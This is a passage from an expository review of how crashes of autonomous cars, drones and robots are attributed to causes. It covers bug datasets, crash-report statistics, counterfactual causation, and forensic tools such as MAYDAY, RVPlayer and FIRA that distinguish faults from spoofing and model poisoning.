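*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) examined Apollo and Autoware, two open-source systems for driving cars. The team searched for accepted changes with words such as "fix", "bug" or "fault" in the title or tags. Two researchers examined each change separately, then resolved their differences. They counted 499 bugs, although the 256 in Autoware would fall to 211 without duplicate reports.

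The last column of the table below counts only bugs that affected driving, such as by disturbing a car's speed, path or position in the lane. Its figures are totals from Garcia and colleagues' breakdown of causes by symptom.

| Root cause | Apollo | Autoware | All bugs | Bugs that affected driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect algorithm | 74 (30%) | 65 (25%) | 139 (28%) | 70 (50%) |
| Incorrect configuration | 34 (14%) | 102 (40%) | 136 (27%) | 5 (4%) |
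| Incorrect documentation | 36 (15%) | 13 (5%) | 49 (10%) | 0 |
| Everything else | 99 (41%) | 76 (30%) | 175 (35%) | 65 (46%) |
| Total | 243 | 256 | 499 | 140 |

Incorrect configuration is the most common cause of bugs in Autoware, but it rarely affects driving, because 79 of the 136 configuration bugs stopped the software from building and so could not cause a crash. An investigator who used 27% as the base rate for configuration errors in crashes would overestimate it by a factor of about seven.

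Apollo accounts for 100 of the 140 driving bugs. Garcia and colleagues warn that its developers may have put more effort into finding and fixing such bugs, so the count doesn't necessarily mean Apollo is worse at driving.

Results differ between projects. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises a study of 235 bugs in OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that people can add to many existing cars. The largest group, at 31%, involved the interface with different car models, followed by planning and control at 26%. Software written for a single type of car would have far fewer interface bugs. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) covers Apollo and Autoware again with a larger collection of 1,331 bug fixes, but mainly classifies how developers repaired each bug. Corrections to the flow of data through the program accounted for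 364 of 2,473 recorded symptoms. This classification is useful for repairing such software, but a type of repair is not quite the same as a cause.

In *ROBUST*, Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2024) collected 221 bugs from seven projects that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), widely used software for building robots. The projects include a small wheeled robot, industrial arms and MAVROS, which connects ROS to the autopilots of drones and other vehicles. A bug could have several labels, so the shares of bugs with each label add up to more than 100%.

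| Type of fault | Bugs | Share of the 221 |
|---|---|---|
| General programming | 123 | 56% |
| Building, installing and starting the software | 77 | 35% |
| Changes elsewhere that the code did not follow | 37 | 17% |
| Configuration at run time | 28 | 13% |
| Timing and shared resources | 20 | 9% |
| Wrong model of the robot or its surroundings | 20 | 9% |
| Hardware, firmware or operating system | 8 | 4% |

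Timperley and colleagues chose the projects deliberately, partly because they knew them well, and warn against applying these proportions to robot software in general. They tested their labels by classifying 30 bugs again, and found that three had a wrong label and three were missing one. They put the accuracy of individual labels at 97%, but they seem to have counted only the wrong labels as errors. With an average of about 3.5 labels per bug, counting the missing labels too would give about 94%.

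The 4% for hardware and related causes is a poor measure of how often hardware fails. A robot's owner who finds a broken sensor replaces it and has no reason to report a bug. Hardware problems usually reach the collection because the software handled them badly. In one case, after someone unplugged the cable between a robot and its computer, the driver program tried to read from a Bluetooth device instead and sometimes crashed. A repair log might have listed the same event as a loose cable rather than a software bug.

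*An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) identifies 364 bugs in the interactions between a robot's programs, its hardware and its environment, and analyses 121 of them. Because the study looked specifically for these bugs, its count doesn't show how common they are among robot failures in general.

Some bugs in these collections would be hard to recognise from a flight log. In MAVROS, a mistake in a parameter's name made a robot report its position as (x, x, x) instead of (x, y, z). An investigator who saw only the reported positions might well have suspected the receiver.

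### Crash reports for driverless cars

Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated cars. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) uses 2,703 of these records, each with 137 fields, up to July 2024. Level 2 cars assist a human driver who must keep watching the road, while Level 4 cars drive themselves under certain conditions.

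The fields describe the collision, including the car's mileage, what it hit, which parts of the vehicles touched, how the other vehicle was moving beforehand and whether an airbag opened. A car that brakes for a real obstacle and one that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there could both be recorded as struck from behind. The study looks for groups of similar crashes and features that tend to occur together. This could show, for example, that one type of collision is more common in the dark, but not whether the camera failed because of the darkness or the planning software made a bad choice.

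The number of records can also differ from the number of crashes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that several reports may describe the same incident, that early information may be incomplete or unverified, and that some companies have better access to crash information than others. It also warns against treating counts as measures of risk. For example, a fleet that reports 10 crashes in 1 million miles has a quarter as many crashes as one that reports 40 in 10 million miles, but two and a half times the crash rate.

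*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the federal reports of crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS) with a US government sample of ordinary crashes. Such a comparison can show how automated cars' crashes differ from human drivers', but it does not by itself identify a cause inside the car. Some reported crashes have no such cause. If a human driver hits a driverless car stopped at a red light, for example, the crash is recorded even though every part of the driverless car worked.

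Disengagement reports record occasions during testing when the automated system stopped driving and a person took over, so they include many failures that never led to a crash. But cautious test drivers take over early, sometimes before it is clear that anything is wrong, so a company with cautious drivers could report more disengagements than one with worse software. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* distinguishes these interventions from crashes. Adding the two together would mix near misses, false alarms and accidents.

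### Robots run by learned models

In some newer robots, one trained model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed failures of a system in which a planner gives such a model one subtask at a time. The robot had to move around simulated rooms, fetch objects and open things. It tried each of 20 tasks five times and failed 81 of the 100 attempts.

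| Stage of the failure | Attempts | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the task | 17 | 21.0% |
| Moving to the right place | 21 | 25.9% |
| Handling the object | 43 | 53.1% |

Wang and colleagues attributed each failure to the earliest error that the robot did not recover from and that stopped it completing the task. If the robot dropped a cup but picked it up within three further planning attempts, the drop did not count. If it never picked up the cup, they blamed the grasp and not the later failure to put the cup on the shelf. AI systems proposed the labels. People checked them against the videos, the planner's records and the simulator's exact account of where every object was, which has no equivalent in a crash investigation.

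Under this rule, an attempt with an early fatal planning error counts under planning, even if the robot would also have fumbled the object later. So 53.1% probably understates how often handling would have gone wrong. Of the 62 attempts that did not fail in planning or movement, 43 (69%) failed in handling.

The same model succeeded in 80% of tests on single subtasks. Part of the drop to 19%, which Wang and colleagues find surprisingly large, is expected because the tasks had between 2 and 15 subtasks. If each subtask had an independent 80% chance of success, a chain of seven would succeed only about 21% of the time. The comparison is inexact because the robot could retry.

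Wang and colleagues also used the diagnosis to choose repairs, which few failure records allow. Without changing the trained model, they added aids for planning, positioning and grasping, and the success rate rose from 19% to 47%. On two tasks with a real robot, successes rose from 5 to 13 in 20 attempts. These results support the diagnosis, although some of the aids might have helped even if the shares of failures assigned to each cause had been wrong.

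These failures happened in a simulator, where cameras don't wear out and nobody interferes with the signals. The three categories are stages of a task, so a broken sensor on a real robot would have to go under whichever stage it disrupted.

Real recordings are harder to label than simulated ones. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* compares models' explanations of failures in the RoboFail videos of kitchen tasks with those of experts. According to an automated judge, the best model matched the experts in 76% of simulated cases but only 57% of real ones. The match on real robots fell to about 43% when the researchers sampled video frames at fixed intervals instead of picking out moments of change.

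The same method sorted dashcam videos of car crashes, which had no expert labels. One category is rear-end collisions caused by following too closely. This category describes what the car did wrong, but a faulty distance sensor, a planning bug and a slippery road could all lead to it.

### How the sample decides the commonest cause

| Record | Sample | Commonest cause | Causes it would mostly miss |
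|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson and Murphy, 2003 | 13 robots over two years | robot platform, 42% | attacks |
| Thierauf and Scheutz | 445 dives by one vehicle | hardware, share unpublished | attacks |
| Garcia and colleagues | 499 bugs in two driving systems | incorrect algorithm, 28% | worn parts, weather, attacks |
| Timperley and colleagues | 221 bugs in seven projects | general programming, 56% | worn parts, weather, attacks |
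| *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* | 2,703 crash records | describes collisions, not causes | most causes inside the car |
| Wang and colleagues | 81 failures in simulation | handling objects, 53% | broken hardware, attacks |

Hardware is the most common recorded cause of failure when crews or field researchers keep the records, while software is the most common when programmers keep them. Part of this difference is real, since deep-sea pressure causes mechanical problems that a car doesn't have. But the selection effect alone can be large enough to reverse which cause appears more common, as an invented example shows.

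Suppose a fleet of delivery drones has 100 failures in a year. Worn parts cause 40, bugs cause 30, reflections and other features of the surroundings cause 25, and attacks cause 5. The repair workshop learns of 90% of the failures from worn parts and 20% of the rest. The programmers' bug list includes 80% of the failures from bugs, 5% of those from worn parts and 20% of the rest.

| True cause | All failures | In the workshop's records | In the bug list |
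|---|---|---|---|
| Worn parts | 40 | 36 | 2 |
| Bugs | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Surroundings | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacks | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 48 | 32 |

Worn parts make up 75% of the workshop's records, and bugs make up 75% of the bug list. Both records describe the same fleet in the same year, and nobody has made a mistake. In general, if cause i is behind a share pᵢ of all failures and a record captures a fraction cᵢ of those, its share in the record is

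    pᵢ × cᵢ / (p₁ × c₁ + p₂ × c₂ + ...)

An analyst who knew the capture rates could divide each count by its rate and recover the true numbers. In the workshop's records, 36 / 0.9 gives 40 worn parts and 6 / 0.2 gives 30 bugs. Researchers rarely know the capture rates for real records, and if a rate is zero, the method fails.

The example also assumes that everyone labels the failures correctly, which is optimistic. Technicians mostly find causes they can repair. If a technician replaces a drone's receiver and the next flight goes well, the technician will probably write "faulty receiver", even if a spoofer caused the failure and had left before that flight. An intermittent software bug that didn't recur would be mislabelled in the same way.

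### Why attacks are almost absent

None of these records contains a usable count of attacks. Neither Carlson and Murphy's classification nor Thierauf and Scheutz's has a category for attacks, so the absence of attacks from their records is not evidence of whether any occurred.

Bug collections record weaknesses that an attacker might use, not attacks. Garcia and colleagues classified only 5 of their 499 bugs (1%) under security and safety, and did so only when the report explicitly described the bug as a security or safety problem. They think many of the driving bugs were probably dangerous too. They also found 53 bugs that crashed part of the software, 20 of them in the part that interprets sensor data, and note that a skilled attacker might be able to turn such a crash into an attack.

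Timperley and colleagues first tried to classify the bugs they studied with a standard list of software weaknesses that is mainly about security. Most of the bugs did not fit, so they developed their own categories. This suggests that most of the bugs robot developers report and fix are ordinary mistakes. It doesn't show how often anyone exploits the rest, because a developer who fixes a bug usually can't tell whether someone had exploited it.

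A count of zero can be informative if investigators looked. Suppose they examine n failures and find no attacks, and would recognise a real attack with probability d. If attacks cause a share p of failures, and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p × d)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

    p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

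If 300 drone crashes include no recorded attacks, the upper limit on the share caused by attacks depends on how many attacks investigators would recognise. The limit is 1% if they would recognise every attack, 10% if they would recognise one in ten, and 100% if they would recognise one in a hundred, in which case the record is compatible with any rate. The share they would recognise, d, is probably low for most operators, because hardly any of the researchers and engineers whom Ahmed and colleagues interviewed knew of a reliable way to tell faults from attacks.

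There is some reason to think that large attacks are rare, or at least would not stay hidden. A transmitter that misled every receiver in a district would bring down several drones within minutes, and an operator would notice the cluster even if the report form had no box for attacks. An attack on a single drone would leave no such pattern. People who have set up instruments to look for interference have found it, as Clements and colleagues did with data from ground stations. This shows that a lack of reports can reflect a lack of instruments, though it doesn't establish how often interference causes crashes.

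The low counts therefore don't show whether attacks on drones and cars in public places are rare or common. Operators could improve the evidence by recording, for each failure, whether anyone checked for an attack and what test they used. The operator with 300 crashes might have suitable radio records for 60 of them, chosen without regard to the suspected cause. If a reliable test found no attack in any of the 60, the upper limit on the share of crashes caused by attacks would be 3/60, or 5%. This is weaker than the 1% that comes from treating all 300 crashes as attack-free, but the operator could defend it.

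## Experiments in which the true cause is known

When researchers plant the bug, bad setting or false signal themselves, they can check whether a method identifies the true cause, which they can't do with field records. Several groups have tested attribution methods for drones, ground robots and cars this way, and most report that their method is right more than 90% of the time. How well these results apply to real crashes depends on which crashes the researchers chose to create.

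### The counterfactual test

A counterfactual test checks whether the failure would still have happened if one factor had been different. If the delivery drone would have stayed on its route without the spoofer, the spoofer was a cause of the crash. An investigator with a good simulator can run this test by repeating the flight without the false signal.

Joint causes make the result harder to interpret. Suppose the drone crashes only when reflections and an estimator bug occur together. Removing either one prevents the crash, so both are causes. The test does not rank them, and an investigator who stops after removing the bug will miss the reflections.

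The simple test can miss a cause when there is a backup cause. Suppose a spoofer steers the drone into a building, but the drone's receiver was also failing, and its wrong position fixes would have led the drone into the same building without the spoofer. Removing the spoofer would not have prevented the crash, so by the simple test the spoofer did not cause it, even though the drone was following the spoofer's signal when it hit the building.

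The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with this problem in their definition of an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event. They describe a case as a set of equations. For the drone, each variable is 1 if something happens and 0 if it doesn't:

    F = S              it follows the false signal if there is a spoofer
    W = R and not F    otherwise it follows a worn receiver's bad fixes
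    C = F or W         it crashes if it follows either

In the actual crash there was a spoofer (S = 1) and a worn receiver (R = 1), so F = 1, W = 0 and C = 1. Setting S to 0 makes W equal to 1, and the drone still crashes. But a simplified version of Halpern's 2015 definition of a cause lets the investigator hold other variables at their actual values. The drone never followed the worn receiver's own fixes, so the investigator can hold W at 0. Setting S to 0 then prevents the crash, so the spoofer counts as a cause. The worn receiver doesn't count, because the drone crashes without it whichever other variables are held at their actual values. To test the spoofer this way in a simulator, the investigator removes it and also blocks the receiver's own errors.

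The answer depends on the equations. If the investigator leaves out F and W and writes C = S or R, the spoofer and the worn receiver become interchangeable, and under Halpern's version only the two together are the cause. To justify the more detailed equations, an investigator needs evidence of which signal the receiver was following.

### From a crash to a region of code

*From Control Model to Program* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes MAYDAY, a system for finding the bug behind a drone crash. MAYDAY relies on the way drone software splits control of movement in each direction into stages. A position controller sets a target speed, a velocity controller turns this into a target acceleration, and an acceleration controller sends its output towards the motors.

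Before the flight, MAYDAY maps the links between these controllers onto the program's code and adds extra logging to about 40% of its basic blocks, which are short runs of instructions that always execute together. After a crash, the investigation has three steps:

1. MAYDAY compares each controller's target with what the drone actually did, and with what the mission required. Working backwards from the crash, it finds when each lasting gap began. The controller with the earliest gap is the starting point.
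2. It works out how a bad value could have reached that controller. The possible routes are the processing of sensor data, a changed setting, a mission command, or a miscalculation in the controller itself.
3. It follows that route back through the program's log and lists the code involved, which a person then reads.

Kim and colleagues simulated ten accidents using real bugs from ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot. For each accident, MAYDAY narrowed the search to between 22 and 137 lines of code, which always included the bug. The search covered 7 to 50 basic blocks, but would have covered more than 4,000 in every case without the extra logging and the map of the controllers.

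In one of these accidents, an operator slowed a drone to 15 centimetres a second for filming, and it then ignored every command to speed up. The software should have rejected any speed below 20 centimetres a second, but it compared that minimum with the drone's existing speed setting instead of the new one, so it accepted the command. Once the setting was 15, the same comparison rejected every later change. MAYDAY narrowed the search to 44 lines of code.

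All ten accidents had a software bug of the kind MAYDAY looks for. Kim and colleagues state that MAYDAY is not suitable for spoofing, because the cause then lies outside the program. Investigators can use it to find which code to read once other evidence points to the software, but the tests don't show that it can establish the software was at fault.

Finding the bug also does not show whether a crash was an accident or an attack. In another of the ten cases, an operator raised a velocity setting to compensate for a heavier package, and the drone lost control after its next sharp turn. The software did not check whether the new value was safe. Kim and colleagues note that an attacker could exploit the same weakness. The same command would then cause the same crash, and tracing it would lead to the same 89 lines of code.

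### Finding the sensor under attack

*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that identifies which sensors are under attack during the flight, so that the drone can ignore those and keep using the rest.

The researchers first fly each vehicle 15 to 25 times without an attack. They record how much each quantity, such as position or heading, changes between time steps, and set a limit for that change, e:

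    δ = median(e) + 3 × standard deviation(e)

During a mission, a separate detector raises the first alarm. The method then checks two recent changes in every quantity:

    |state(t) − state(t−1)| > δ    and    |state(t−2) − state(t−3)| > δ

If both changes exceed the limit, the method labels the quantity and the sensor that supplies it as malicious. Requiring two large changes prevents a single jolt from counting as an attack.

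Dash and colleagues call this causal analysis and express it as a factor graph, which breaks a complicated probability into small functions. But with the functions they chose, the result for each quantity reduces to the two comparisons above. The method doesn't estimate what the drone would have done without the attack, so it is not a counterfactual test.

In 100 simulated missions, with one to four types of sensor under attack, the method identified the right sensors 95% of the time on average. Three simpler methods, which compared predicted and measured values, were right 56% to 62.5% of the time. On three real drones and a ground rover, the method averaged 92% to 98%. The researchers had no equipment for physical attacks, so they altered the sensor readings in software.

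These figures measure how well the method finds the location of a disturbance, not its cause. A failing receiver whose reported position jumped around would also exceed both limits. The method would label it malicious, because the only other label is "benign".

The test for false alarms did not cover that case. Dash and colleagues simulated 20 flights in a wind of 15 kilometres an hour, with no attack and no failing sensor, and reported a false-alarm rate of 5%. One false alarm in 20 flights is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 25%.

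The method would also miss slow drift, because its limits for position range from 2.5 to 6.5 metres between time steps. Dash and colleagues tested gradually growing errors, but they report whether the drone recovered, not whether the method identified the right sensor.

### Replaying a flight with one factor changed

To run a counterfactual test on a crash, an investigator has to repeat the flight with something changed. A drone that flew differently would have measured different things, so feeding the recorded sensor readings back into the software isn't enough. *RVPLAYER* (Choi, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) presents a system that avoids this problem by recording outside disturbances separately.

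Like Roy and Dey's observer, RVPlayer runs a model alongside the real drone to estimate the disturbance. The estimate is the difference between the actual rate at which the drone's state changes, ṡ, and the rate that the model predicts, ṡₘ:

    d̂ = ṡ − ṡₘ

After a crash, RVPlayer repeats the mission in a simulator with the recorded commands and disturbances. If the simulated drone ends up where investigators found the real one, RVPlayer treats the log as accurate and searches for a change that would have prevented the crash. Otherwise, it treats the sensor data as false and searches for the sensor responsible.

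In the main example, somebody tampers with a delivery drone by raising a setting in its velocity controller from 0.6 to 5.7. The drone flies straight routes with gentle turns for several days without trouble, then crashes when it makes a sharp turn in a strong gust.

| Change in the replay | Result |
|---|---|
| None | crash |
| Undo the tampered setting | the drone steadies itself |
| Undo an unrelated change of setting | crash |
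| Remove the gust | the drone steadies itself |

The setting and the gust are joint causes. Choi and colleagues call the setting the root cause and the gust its triggering condition, but the replays provide no basis for ranking one above the other. Singling out the setting makes practical sense because a drone with the original value would have survived the gust, and an operator can correct a setting but not the weather.

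In this case, MAYDAY traced the failure to the position controller, although the tampered setting was in the velocity controller. Every controller looked abnormal within a tenth of a second of the turn, so it was hard to tell which had gone wrong first. In Kim and colleagues' own test with the heavier package, which involved a similar setting, a turn alone was enough to cause the crash. The lasting gap began about 2,400 control cycles after the turn, and MAYDAY found the right controller. Looking for the earliest symptom seems to work when trouble builds gradually, but not when a gust disturbs everything at once.

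Identifying the right controller would not have been enough to find the cause, because its settings had changed five other times during the same period. RVPlayer looks for the smallest set of changes that prevents the crash while leaving the earlier part of the flight as it was. It does this with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising sets. In the tests with changed settings and strong disturbances, the search took 74 to 178 replays and between 33 minutes and about two and a half hours.

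This search can also partly handle backup causes. If two bad settings would each have caused the crash, only undoing both prevents it, so the search can return the pair. It would not show which setting actually brought the drone down, the question that Halpern and Pearl's definition addresses.

### Working outwards from the wreck

When the replay doesn't end at the crash site, RVPlayer first compares the last satellite fix with the location of the wreck, the one position that nobody can have falsified. If they agree, it uses the satellite data to check the barometer, then checks the motion sensors by replaying the flight with their data alone, and finally checks the compass.

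In one test, the researchers inserted bursts of false gyroscope readings too short for the log to capture. The replayed roll angle did not match the recorded one, so RVPlayer checked the sensors. The satellite receiver and barometer passed, but the motion sensors failed. RVPlayer thus found the cause without a direct record of it in the log, though it placed the start of the attack about a second too late.

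To estimate the start time, the method subtracts a trusted sensor's position reading from the suspect sensor's. If the false position starts to drift at a steady rate c, the second derivative of the difference has a spike of about c × f, where f is the number of readings per second. With a drift of half a metre per second and ten readings per second, the spike is about 5 m/s², which should stand out against the small errors of a healthy motion sensor. But a worn receiver that suddenly began drifting at the same rate would produce the same spike.

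The first check could also give the wrong result if the fault was temporary. Suppose reflected signals caused errors in the delivery drone's satellite positions for twenty seconds, then cleared just before the impact. The last satellite fix would match the location of the wreck, so the receiver would pass. The motion sensors might then look faulty because their readings, though correct, had differed from the receiver's during those twenty seconds.

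### What the 1,194 attacks were

Choi and colleagues tested RVPlayer on six drones and rovers, four of them real, and on recordings of five car journeys. Of the 1,194 attack instances, 1,146 (96%) were the same kind of satellite spoofing, which the researchers added to the five car recordings at different times, so the test was less broad than the total suggests. Of these 1,146, 1,001 moved the car far enough to count as an accident. The cars had two sources of position, satellites and lidar, and only the satellite data was false. RVPlayer had to identify the source that disagreed with the car's true position.

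The other 48 instances, on drones and rovers, were more varied and included tampered settings, false readings from several kinds of sensor, and safety checks with badly chosen thresholds. The comparison with other methods used 38 attacks on drones and rovers, 30 of the attacks on cars, and 10 accidents caused by strong natural disturbances. RVPlayer identified the cause of all 68 attacks and did not report an attack in any of the 10 accidents. MAYDAY found the right region of code in 6 of the 12 cases with tampered settings. Having no false alarms in 10 cases is a good result, but still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 26%.

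The researchers also made 18 flights with three real drones in an urban area. For these flights, they defined an accident as a drone straying more than a metre from its route. Wind alone never caused one. On nine of the flights, they degraded the satellite data to imitate the effect of tall buildings. Five of those flights ended in an accident, and RVPlayer traced all five to the satellite receiver.

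These flights are the tests closest to the delivery drone's situation, and they show that RVPlayer has the same limit as Dash and colleagues' method. Its output was "GPS", the same as for a spoofed receiver. Choi and colleagues knew the cause was signal loss because they had produced it themselves. Their procedure treats any mismatch between the replay and the wreck as spoofing, so an investigator would still have to find out why the satellite data was wrong.

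Mechanical faults could also make RVPlayer's results misleading, because d̂ includes everything the model fails to predict. If a worn motor delivered too little thrust, the drone would move differently than the model predicted, and the log would record the difference as an outside disturbance. An investigator who then removed the disturbance from the replay and saw no crash might blame the wind. The reported tests include no worn motors.

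### Whether the simulated alternative is right

Normally nobody can check a counterfactual, because the alternative never happened. Choi and colleagues partly got around this with a real drone. They flew it around a square and changed three settings during the flight, then flew the route again with different combinations of those changes left out, five times for each combination. These repeat flights closely matched altered replays of the first flight.

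This is better evidence than the accuracy figures because it compares a simulated alternative with a real one. But the flights were in a light breeze, and none ended in a crash. For the tampered drone, the researchers could not reproduce the same gust outdoors, so they compared the replays with another simulation.

A simulator is also most likely to be wrong during a crash. RVPlayer's model comes from data on normal flights, but a drone that is tumbling or flying at an extreme angle can behave quite differently. The recorded disturbance also stays the same in every replay, whereas a real drone that had turned more gently might have met the gust a second later or at a different angle, or been sheltered from it by a building. Undoing a setting just before the crash changes little else, so the replay is fairly trustworthy. The longer the altered flight continues, the less reason there is to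 think that the recorded wind still applies.

### Missing log entries

Replay depends on the log, and a log can be missing most of its events. The autopilots that Choi and colleagues describe give writing to the memory card a lower priority than controlling the vehicle. When there is too much to do in one control cycle, the autopilot may skip some tasks along with their log entries. On a real drone with two detailed logging options switched on, 85.6% of log events were missing.

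That figure comes from one configuration on a slow processor, so it is not an average for drones. But the missing entries are unlikely to be a random sample, because the busiest cycles lose the most. Logging more detail can also add to the load that causes the losses. If most of a log is missing, the signal that appears to change first may be only the first one the autopilot had time to record.

Storage also limits how much a drone can record. Choi and colleagues calculate that recording every type of message would take 13.82 gigabytes a day on a PX4 drone and 5.3 on an ArduPilot drone. RVPlayer saves space by recording disturbances in detail only when the model's prediction is poor. It also stores every change of setting and, twice a second, the drone's position, orientation and sensor readings. For the tampered drone it needed 0.17 gigabytes a day, compared with 4.04 for the built-in log.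 MAYDAY needs much more, about 1.3 gigabytes for half an hour, because it records which parts of the program ran.

### Investigating without the wreck

These methods don't help if the drone's memory card can't be recovered. *FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for such cases, which uses data the drone sent back before it crashed. The system investigates one possible cause of failure, a learned model that interprets camera images and keeps adjusting during the flight. An attacker can "poison" this model, or make it learn something false, by placing misleading objects in the camera's view. Examining the operator's own copy of the model would not reveal the poisoning, because that copy dates from before the flight.

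FIRA works in four steps:

1. Before the flight, it analyses the drone's software and draws a graph of which program modules send data to which. The graph had 400 to 609 modules in the tests. It also includes the parts of the learned model that most affect each of the model's outputs.
2. During the flight, the drone sends home module messages and updates to the most important parts of the model. The radio link is too slow for everything, so modules with many connections or rapidly changing data report more often.
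3. After the crash, FIRA finds the moment when motor power became abnormal and traces messages backwards from there to build a chain of events.
4. If the learned model is in that chain, FIRA applies the updates to the operator's copy and runs an existing test for poisoning.

Huang and colleagues created 48 crashes in a simulator by running each of four versions of drone software on each of four tasks at all three radio speeds. The tasks were following a target, avoiding obstacles, navigating and landing. FIRA correctly attributed 46 of the 48 crashes to the model, the reported 95.8%.

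In one of the two misses, the link was too slow, so FIRA found two corrupted categories in a landing model but not the one that had caused the crash. In the other, FIRA failed to detect the poisoning of a target-following model at the middle radio speed, though it succeeded at the lowest and highest speeds. The extra data sent at the middle speed came mostly from healthy parts of the model and hid the signs of poisoning.

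The learned model was poisoned in all 48 crashes, so a program that always named the model as the cause would have scored 100%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that wind or a flat battery could bring down a drone whose model was giving correct commands, and that this could lead to a false attribution, but they do not report trying FIRA on such a crash.

They do provide some indirect evidence. Before the poisoning, the models that FIRA rebuilt from the transmitted data gave the attacker's intended wrong answer in 0 to 3% of trials, compared with 11% to 24% afterwards. The transmitted data can therefore help to distinguish a poisoned model from a clean one, but this doesn't show that a poisoned model caused a particular crash. A model that steers the drone will be in the chain of events on most flights, so if a gust brought down a drone with a poisoned model, FIRA might well attribute the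 crash to the model. A counterfactual test would check whether a clean model would have avoided the crash, but FIRA can't do this because it has no replay.

### Driverless cars

Replaying a car crash is harder in one respect, because other drivers and pedestrians might have reacted if the car had behaved differently. ROCAS, which Feng, Ye and colleagues presented in 2024, works in simulation. It first alters other road users and objects to find the one that triggered the crash. It then narrows the search to one module of the driving software and changes that module's settings to find which setting was responsible. The researchers applied it to 12 categories of accident.

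ACAV, which Sun, Poskitt and colleagues also presented in 2024, starts from a recording of the crash. It discards the moments unrelated to the collision and searches the rest for the events that led to it. To test it with known causes, the researchers planted errors in Apollo, the open-source driving system, and collected 1,206 crash recordings. ACAV identified the causal events in about 96% of the crashes caused by errors in predicting other road users' movements and about 86% of those caused by errors in planning the car's path.

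Planning errors may be harder to identify because a bad plan can also result from a bad prediction. Prediction errors present the same difficulty, since a faulty or spoofed sensor could cause them. Both systems help developers find what to correct in the software, which is a different task from deciding whether somebody interfered with the car.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

In all these experiments, the researchers knew roughly what kind of cause they were looking for. This makes the task easier than a real investigation, where the cause may be one that nobody has considered.

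| System | Answers it can give | Causes that the tests left out |
|---|---|---|
| MAYDAY | a region of control code | everything except control-software bugs |
| Dash and colleagues' method | each sensor is malicious or benign | sensors that fail by themselves |
| RVPlayer | a setting, a safety threshold, a disturbance or a sensor | worn motors |
| FIRA | the learned model is or is not responsible | crashes with a sound model |

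A high score on attacks is also little evidence that a positive result is correct unless the rate of false attributions is known. Suppose poisoned models cause 10% of an operator's crashes, and FIRA detects 95.8% of those. The chance that a positive result is correct then depends on how often FIRA wrongly attributes the other crashes to the model, which nobody has measured.

| Other crashes wrongly attributed to the model | Chance that a positive result is correct |
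|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 5% | 68% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 50% | 18% |

A more realistic test would use a mixed set of crashes. For the delivery drone, researchers could simulate worn receivers, estimator bugs, reflections and spoofing, and combine two of these in some crashes. They would include a few causes that the method's designers had not heard about, such as a loose propeller, and let the method answer "cannot tell". They would also need to adjust the faults until several causes produced nearly the same position error. Methods would probably score well below 95% on such a set, partly because "cannot tell" would be the only correct answer for some crashes.

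## How far investigators agree on causes

A real crash usually has no planted fault to check an answer against, but researchers can still measure inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different people analysing the same case reach the same result. If two investigators read the same log and name different causes, either one of them is wrong or they have drawn the system's boundary in different places. Most of the evidence on agreement comes from transport and industrial accidents, but a few recent studies cover robots and driverless vehicles.

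### AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and HFACS

AcciMap arranges the factors behind an accident on levels. Equipment and surroundings are at the bottom, with operators, managers, companies, regulators and government above them. For the delivery drone, an analyst might put the wrong position fix near the bottom, the choice of route somewhat higher, and a missing rule about backup positioning near the top. The analyst then draws a line from each factor to the ones it influenced.

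STAMP-CAST combines an accident model, Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, with a procedure for applying it, Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory. It treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst first diagrams who or what controls what. A regulator sets rules for the drone's operator, the operator sends missions to the drone, and the flight software commands the motors, with feedback at each step. The analyst then looks for control actions that were missing or wrong and for feedback that failed. If a receiver reported positions without any warning about signal quality, that would be a feedback failure, whether reflections or a spoofer had corrupted the signal.

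The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) focuses on human error and its causes. It has 19 categories on four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that contribute to them, supervision, and the organisation. The conditions include physical surroundings, such as weather and lighting, and the design of equipment and controls.

These methods produce a set of contributing factors and were not built to decide whether a worn receiver or a spoofer caused a failure. The studies below mostly measure whether analysts classify the same factors in the same way.

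### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two people give the same answer, but it can be very misleading when one answer is rare. Suppose two investigators each label 100 drone crashes "attack" or "no attack". Each labels five crashes "attack", with no crash in common. They agree on 90% of the crashes, even though they never agree that an attack occurred.

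Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement, Dₒ, with the disagreement to expect if the same labels were shuffled at random, Dₑ:

    α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Alpha is 1 when investigators agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Here the investigators disagree on 10% of crashes, and shuffling their labels would produce disagreement on about 9.5%, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.095, or about −0.05. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. For ratings on a scale, a version of alpha gives more weight to a disagreement between 1 and 5 than to one between 4 and 5.

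### Thirty analysts and one crash

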